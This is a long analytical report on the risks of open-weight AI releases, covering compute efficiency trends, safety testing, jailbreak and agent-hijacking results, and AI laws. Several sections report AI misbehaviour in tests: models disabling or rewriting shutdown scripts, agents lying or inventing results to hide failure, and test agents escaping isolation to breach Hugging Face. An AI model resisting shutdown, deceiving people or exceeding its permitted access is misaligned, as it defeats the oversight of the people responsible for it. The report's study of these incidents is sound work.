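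Estimates for language models differ much more, from about 3 times a year to about 60. This is partly because some estimates include better training data and distillation, which help later developers catch up with an old result but may do little to advance the frontier. Estimates also depend on the test used. In one comparison by Epoch AI, distillation appeared to reduce the computing needed by a factor of several on science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on mathematics.

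*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points to two further problems with most estimates. They infer progress from the general relation between computing and performance instead of measuring what each invention contributed. They also don't account for the possibility that an invention saves more computing in a large training run than in a small one. Epoch AI believes this is true of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If so, a small team gains less from some of the most important advances than the estimated rates of progress imply.

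These differences have very large effects after a few years. Suppose a capability needs C₀ = 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years the requirement is

C = C₀ / gᵗ.

The costs below assume three years, the efficiency of V3's main training stage and a constant $2 per chip-hour.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computing needed after three years | Cost of the final run |
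|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | $160 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | $750,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $750 |

At the slowest rate, the team would need about as much money as DeepSeek spent on V3's final run. At six times a year, a small company could afford the training. At 60 times a year, one rented chip could do the work in about 16 days, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could last three years for broad capabilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if even distillation could fit a model's full range of abilities into one a hundred times smaller. A rate of 60 may describe how quickly small models catch up on certain tests, but it is a poor guide to what a small team could train by itself in 2029. A cost of $750,000 to $6 million, not counting experiments and salaries, is more believable.

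### How far behind are open models?

After a closed model is released, a team that relies on published weights must wait for an open model that equals it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used outside data to put the general delay at four to eight months.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. A shorter delay gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the tests covered separate cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks, and that the open models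 were much cheaper to run.

A model a few months behind can still be much less capable when the frontier is moving fast. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later jointly tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, including on how far it could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. The open model's abilities matter more than its rank to someone defending a hospital network today.

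These delays also depend on what companies choose to publish. If a closed developer withholds its best model for several months, an open model can appear to catch up sooner than it has. If the main open developers stopped publishing, the delay would grow even if their technology kept improving. Epoch AI notes that companies often change their minds about whether to release models openly. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Baidu did the reverse in 2025, partly because of R1's success. A small team that only runs or adapts open models therefore depends on decisions at a few large companies.

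### How much harm can small models do?

Weaker models than these may be enough for some crimes. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examines what people could do with models of under 30 billion weights, which run on ordinary computers. Puri, of the American research organisation RAND, argues that policies aimed at large amounts of computing, such as legal compute thresholds and export controls on chips, overlook these models.

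The first part of the study uses test results for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. For each date, Puri took all models above a given average score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes, meaning that about a quarter of them were smaller. For models averaging above 35 per cent, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell for the other score thresholds Puri examined, which ranged from 30 to 50 per cent.

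The second part estimates how much computing four kinds of harmful campaign would need: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, automated political posts, phone fraud with cloned voices, and fake nude images used for blackmail. Puri based the scale of each on real events, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit. Puri then ran small models on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, to estimate how much computing it would take to generate the text, sound and images. Finally, Puri varied the assumptions in simulations and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for what the method had missed.

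A single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could have met much of the range of computing estimates for every campaign, and US export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s would have exceeded even the highest estimates, and Puri found that a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

Puri reports that five legitimate tasks each need more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, which would mean that a government limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work. But the study's own numbers do not support this for all five tasks. The table compares Puri's estimates for the legitimate tasks with totals for the two text-based campaigns, calculated from Puri's ranges for the number and length of messages and the size of the model.

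| Task | Total operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| *Fraudulent email campaign* | 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| *Political posting campaign* | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car over four hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
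| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

The call centre and the email filter need less computing than either campaign. The filter's figure is probably too low, since 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, while Puri counts 800,000. Correcting this would raise the figure to about 10¹⁶. The ranking also depends on how long each task runs, because a month of filtering takes far more computing than a day. A weaker version of Puri's practical conclusion still holds. Protein research and advertising need at least as much computing as these campaigns, so a limit on computing alone could not separate them from the campaigns.

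The study has other limits. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 per cent, so the data are weak evidence about recent models, and developers may have tuned some models to the tests. Puri also simulated the computing that a campaign needs, but did not measure whether the campaign would succeed or whether its fake messages would fool their targets. Puri acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough for all four campaigns, but cites an experiment in which an open model with 7 billion weights changed people's political views more than a human control group did.

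The four campaigns are forms of fraud, blackmail and propaganda. A shortage of computing will not prevent these, but the study did not test whether a small model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Those tasks may need a much larger model. Puri accepts that limits on computing would still help against harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones.

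### Do large developers reach the danger first?

Falling costs also help large developers, and Pilz and colleagues argue that this gives society some protection. They distinguish the access effect of better efficiency, which lets more people train a model of a given standard, from the performance effect, which lets everybody train a better model for the same money. A company that spends $100 million will therefore usually reach a new capability before a team that spends $1 million, and will have a more capable model by the time the team reaches it.

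If this is right, most dangerous capabilities will first appear at a few large companies that governments can identify and question. Those companies could test for these capabilities and warn others before small teams can reproduce them. Governments could use that time to control other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, and the companies could offer their stronger models for defence. Large developers have also increased their spending faster than others, which would lengthen their lead.

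If the first model with a capability costs $160 million to train and a small team can spend $1 million, the team has to wait until training becomes 160 times more efficient. As a rough estimate, that takes 4.6 years if efficiency triples each year, 2.8 years if it improves sixfold each year and 1.2 years if it improves 60-fold.

But publication shortens the wait, as Pilz and colleagues note, because a small team can use an equivalent model as soon as a large developer publishes one. For cyber capabilities, this has recently taken four to seven months. That may be enough time to repair known flaws in major software, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals or build new vaccine factories.

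The lead also matters less when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so richer developers have had little left to gain since then. If models reach a similar limit in how much they can help with a certain attack, small teams will eventually catch up with the leaders. Large companies could still run many more copies of their models for defence.

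In some fields a better model may not protect people from a worse one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very good protein model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defence can also require measures that people reasonably resist, such as software that reads private messages to detect manipulation.

Some dangerous capabilities may first appear in smaller, specialised models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, needed very little computing. Pilz and colleagues put the figure at 10²⁰ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²¹ for the second version. A small academic team came close to matching the second version within seven months, before its full design was public, using 64 V100 chips for four weeks. Specialised biological models like these could become dangerous before any large company has the capability.

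Even a large developer may miss a dangerous capability when testing its model. Users may then discover it only after the model is widely available.

The leading companies' head start may be of little use if the danger is a model that nobody can control. They might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy the model, but they could not safely use it to defend against others. Meanwhile, falling costs would let more teams build one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments may need ways to restrict the development and spread of such models before they become cheap to make.

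## How unsafe have such releases proved?

Published image models have caused widespread harm, mostly through sexual images of real women and children. The evidence on language models is less clear. Testers have repeatedly found weak safeguards in downloadable models, but there are few documented cases of serious harm. Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened at large American laboratories and involved models whose weights the developers had not released.

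### What serious testing involves

A careful developer tests what a model can do, how well its refusals withstand attack and how it behaves as an agent. Testers might measure capability by asking the model to exploit a known software flaw or find the mistake in a virology procedure. They test refusals by making harmful requests, first openly and then in disguise. To study the model as an agent, they build a simulated workplace with email, files and software tools, and watch for harmful actions that nobody requested.

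An open-weight model needs a further test because an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI ran one before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared it with other models. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than the open models then available, but OpenAI judged the difference too small to prevent the release.

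A small team could afford some of this. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine tests of agents' abilities for about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. The UK's AISI gives away its testing software, and researchers have published many sets of harmful requests. Staff and retraining cost more. The rough budget below assumes each evaluator earns $150,000 a year and retraining takes as much computing as the last stage of training DeepSeek's R1.

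| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of one model | $4,400 |
| Three evaluators for two months | $75,000 |
| Retraining for the worst case | $82,000 |
| Total | About $161,000 |

That is about 36 times what DeepScaleR's developers said it cost to train the model. A small mathematics model hardly needs such thorough testing, but a team that adapts a powerful general model could easily spend more on testing than on training.

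Safety testing is difficult for reasons besides its cost. Only a specialist can judge whether an answer about viruses would really help an attacker, and the creators of some biology tests keep the questions private to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. Testing an agent's hacking skills also requires a securely isolated network, which even OpenAI failed to provide in July 2026.

### How much do developers publish?

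In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a count of safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine had results available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and press accounts do not explain the remaining 13.

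A result counted only if it concerned a named model and covered something specific, such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to attack or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model was not enough. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the total includes 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not credit a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, it would score one in eight. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by percentage, because the companies name and divide their releases differently.

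The 3.6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about the most capable models, which matter most. More worryingly, the firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

A company may also test a model and keep the results private, so outsiders can't check them. DeepSeek says it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, has run safety tests since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the accompanying documentation, leaving it unclear whether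 DeepSeek had skipped them or kept them private.

The count is also poor evidence about under-resourced teams, because the nine companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which could each afford the budget above many times over. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches.

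Some Chinese companies have since turned to outside testers. In November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. The same month, Concordia AI published a DeepSeek-funded assessment of a DeepSeek model that had come out three months earlier.

### Jailbreaking and agent hijacking

Press summaries of safety tests often confuse two kinds of attack. In jailbreaking, a user tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user wanted.

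The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for both in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* of September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

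In the separate hijacking tests, agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running American models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The actual rate of hijacking could still be low, because the figure is only a comparison with the American models.

The hijacking result may matter more for a published model. Özcan and colleagues warn that people who download a model can remove its safeguards, so good resistance to jailbreaks would slow casual misusers but not a skilled attacker. Honest users have no reason to remove resistance to hijacking, so it still protects them.

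CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in promoting American models, and its results cover models from 2025. CAISI and AISI later tested how well the open model Kimi K3 could attack software, but that test can't show whether resistance to either kind of attack has improved.

Newer evidence on jailbreaking comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. It found the August 2026 version of V4 Pro much safer than the April version. But *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to the model's refusals. DeepSeek's added guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American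 research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in an earlier test.

DeepSeek had noticed a similar weakness in R1. Its researchers compared R1 with American models on six safety tests, and R1 scored slightly above average. But they found R1 "relatively unsafe" without the separate risk-control system that DeepSeek ran around the model, tech360.tv reported. People who download R1 get the model without that system.

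### Shutdown tests

Concordia AI also tested whether V4 Pro would interfere with its own shutdown. The model worked on a task in an environment containing a script that would shut it down once the task was done. Faisal reports that V4 Pro disabled the script in 40 per cent of relevant runs without DeepSeek's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. In one run it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

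The public summary does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are. If there were 25 runs under each condition, the true rates could plausibly be 23 to 59 per cent without guardrails and 4 to 30 per cent with them. With 250 runs each, the ranges would shrink to 34 to 46 per cent and 9 to 17 per cent, and the guardrails would clearly have helped.

The results may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because V4 Pro showed signs of recognising the test in 80 per cent of the runs without guardrails. A model that detects a test might behave better, or it might treat the test as a puzzle in which getting around the script is part of the task. Concordia AI treats the result as an early warning and cautions against reading intent into it. It also found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or act covertly, so the model probably could not have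 done much with its extra time.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI found similar behaviour in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent, which suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its task. In another test, though, it ignored a clear instruction not to interfere and stopped another agent's program to free up memory.

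Both testers were outside DeepSeek, but their ties to it differed. Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public API and received no money or special access from the company. Concordia AI took a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or block its findings. But Concordia AI also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Wanting to keep these partners may give it a reason to be lenient, though its assessment still reported a 40 per cent failure rate.

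### Harm from image models

The clearest harm from open-weight models involves images. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material, according to Transformer. Runway, which had published this version, eventually deleted it from Hugging Face, but copies still circulate. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, the public dataset that supplied the model's training data. Checking the data before training might have found some of them.

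In *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Most of these were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, so no developer could detect or refuse their requests.

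Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular individuals, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Many of the variants were plainly intended for sexual images, though not every image was sexual, and the number of downloads is not the number of victims.

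These cases show that large developers and small teams can contribute to the same harm. Well-funded companies trained and published the original models, and thousands of people, many working alone on ordinary computers, then adapted them for abuse. Stopping any one of those people from publishing a variant would have achieved little, but better decisions about the original models could have affected them all.

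### Harm from language models

There is less evidence of serious harm from open language models. In December 2025 Transformer noted some reports of cyberattacks that used DeepSeek models, but few concrete cases of serious harm, and said DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think tank's report, calls advanced Chinese models a serious and growing threat to US national security, partly because at least seven Chinese developers now publish highly capable models. That makes future harm more plausible, but it is not evidence that attackers have already caused serious harm.

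The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents for signs of trouble with agents that run on Chinese models. Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get around limits. In one case, agents lied about their abilities to win a simulated business contract. In another, an agent that had failed a task invented results and files to hide the failure. Most of these cases were experiments, many designed to provoke bad behaviour. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped onto the internet or evaded shutdown outside a test.

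The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety because misuse of open models is hard to detect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its closed model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could discover this because the attackers were using its service. It then banned their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen their requests, and investigators might never have learned that they used AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents within China may also go unreported.

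### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is where many experts fear the worst outcomes, but written tests can't show whether a model would help an amateur do the physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

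Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole process, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant on this main outcome or on any single task. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The gap was largest in growing cells, at which 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

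So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main outcome. With groups of this size, AI would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 22 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not dramatically help beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit, or a larger one for people with some training.

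The models have also improved since then, and open models usually catch up with closed ones within months. Someone can now download a model at least as capable in many respects as those in the trial. No comparable laboratory trial has yet tested novices with the models of late 2026.

### What does one more release add?

The internet group in this trial gave Hong and colleagues a baseline for measuring the effect of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that any claim about the dangers of open models needs such a baseline, because marginal risk is what matters. They say an analyst should first specify the threat, then establish how serious it was and how good the defences were before open models existed. The analyst should then look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, ask how hard the new danger would be to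 defend against, and state any assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research, they found that most studies had skipped some of them. A model can write a convincing phishing email, for example, but people could already do that, and email filters and other security software may stop the email whoever wrote it. The research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was too incomplete to show how much open models added to the risk. The researchers found a stronger case for concern about sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and the defences were weak.

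This approach prevents people from blaming open models for what a criminal could do with a search engine. But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success, and each of ten successive models raises that chance by a tenth of its previous value. No single release adds more than about 1.2 percentage points, so each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added very little, yet together the ten releases raise the chance to 13 per cent.

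The estimated risk of a release can also depend on the choice of baseline. If a closed model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it for attackers, an equally capable open model would greatly increase what attackers can do, even though it would not advance the frontier. An analyst who compares the new model only with the best closed one, and ignores the closed model's safeguards, would therefore underestimate the risk.

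Good evidence of harm may also arrive only after a model's weights are published, when nobody can recall them. The method proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues includes uncertainty but does not determine who should bear the burden of proof. People who worry most about a catastrophe want the developer to show that a release is safe, while those who worry more about lost research and competition want critics to show that it is dangerous. Transformer also points out that careless releases weaken everyone's restraint, since a company can ask why it should hold back if dangerous models will exist anyway.

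### Are small teams the main problem?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

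The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. According to the Indian Express, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

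Large companies have also caused harm with models on public services. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

None of these developers lacked the money for safety staff. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight large companies in its safety index, and none scored above the C range. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the Chinese companies received the lowest grades, but every company did very poorly on plans to prevent a catastrophe. The institute's reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents.

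Large laboratories have the most capable models, and the agents that have done damage without anyone asking them to were theirs too, so it would be a mistake to treat small teams as the main source of danger today. But the public record is lopsided, because OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their incidents and published findings, while a small team might never notice that its agent had broken into something.

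A large laboratory's ability to respond after an incident also matters. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools. A team of any size that has published its weights has no such option. A small team's model will usually be less capable than OpenAI's, but if the team has published the weights, its mistake may be permanent.

The Hugging Face attack also suggests that testing for hacking ability can itself be dangerous. Rules that require small teams to do such testing could cause accidents if those teams run capable agents on poorly isolated computers.

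### DeepSeek's release policy

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. On 3 December the company published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of models it considers too risky. It did not announce that it was closing any particular model, and it says it remains committed to open weights.

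The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. DeepSeek will place each model in one of three tiers for each risk, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Inc. Russia describe the tiers as follows.

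| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model is safely below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

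If an L3 model fails, DeepSeek can delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It can still offer the model through its website or API, because it approves those separately. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have released advanced models with reduced capacity for cyberattacks.

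The tiers resemble a test of marginal risk and share its weakness, which is that a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. If another company publishes a more dangerous model, the strongest open model becomes stronger, and a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 may become L1. Improvements in closed models can likewise move a model from L3 to L2.

The strictest tier may also apply less often than it seems. Concordia AI rated the August version of V4 Pro below the frontier in all five of its risk areas (it counts biology and chemistry separately). If DeepSeek had used the same comparison, V4 Pro would have been L1 or L2 in every area, and DeepSeek could have published it without the evidence it requires for L3. Yet this model disabled its shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without guardrails. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy.

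DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage. Nobody has an agreed measure of how much help with a biological weapon is too much. DeepSeek itself sets the lines, decides whether a model is safely below them and keeps the documentation internally. It can change the policy whenever it likes, and it took less than five months to move away from Liang's promise to publish everything.

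## Which laws reach a small team?

None of the main AI laws would require a small team to test a fine-tuned model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. The European Union would require paperwork at most. California, New York and Illinois regulate only models trained with enormous amounts of computing, and China's rules cover services offered to the public but do not clearly cover downloads. Older laws on crime, defective products, personal data and misleading claims apply to developers of any size, but a victim would struggle to prove that a particular release caused the harm.

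### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The rules apply to the "provider", whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a download counts as placing it on the market.

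Providers must document how they built the model, give technical information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, but none of these requirements involves safety testing.

Testing becomes compulsory when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks, attack its own model to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

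Open models get a partial exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model without payment, and the weights and design are public, the provider doesn't have to write the documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

A team that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. Under the Commission's guidelines, this means using more than a third of the original training compute. If the team doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, it must use a fixed limit instead, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. The limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base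 its enforcement on them.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with no revenue could still face a large fine. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

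### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines anyone who trains such a model as a frontier developer, and as a large frontier developer if their annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

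SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report by the day it releases a model. The report gives contact details, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments and their results. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state doesn't approve models, and nothing in SB 53 directly forbids the release of a dangerous one. A large developer could break the law by releasing a model in violation of its framework, but it writes that framework itself.

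SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, because it defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Developers therefore cannot excuse a model by pointing to what other models already offer, so each release does not raise the baseline for judging the next.

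SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue has legal duties but faces no fine under the law for ignoring them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that its duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, signed in March 2026, adopts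 California's thresholds and drops the clause on distillation.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay for its work. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law exempts academic research at New York's universities and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

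Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law uses the same computing threshold as California and New York but adds yearly independent audits of large developers. Neither of the other states requires these audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Incident reporting starts on 1 January 2027, and the safety frameworks, release reports and audits follow a year later, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

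### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023 and have no computing or revenue threshold. Anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must follow rules on content, training data and personal information. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

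The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They mention services offered through an API but not published weights, so it is unclear whether someone who only uploads weights is providing a service. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other Chinese laws allow fines.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties before release | Open weights | Maximum penalty | Start |
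|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above about 10²³ FLOP, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ | Documents, copyright policy and data summary; risk assessment and testing under the stricter rules | Partly exempt unless the model poses systemic risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Short public report; large developers add a framework and risk summaries | No exemption | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
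| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration of large developers | No exemption | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | January 2027 |
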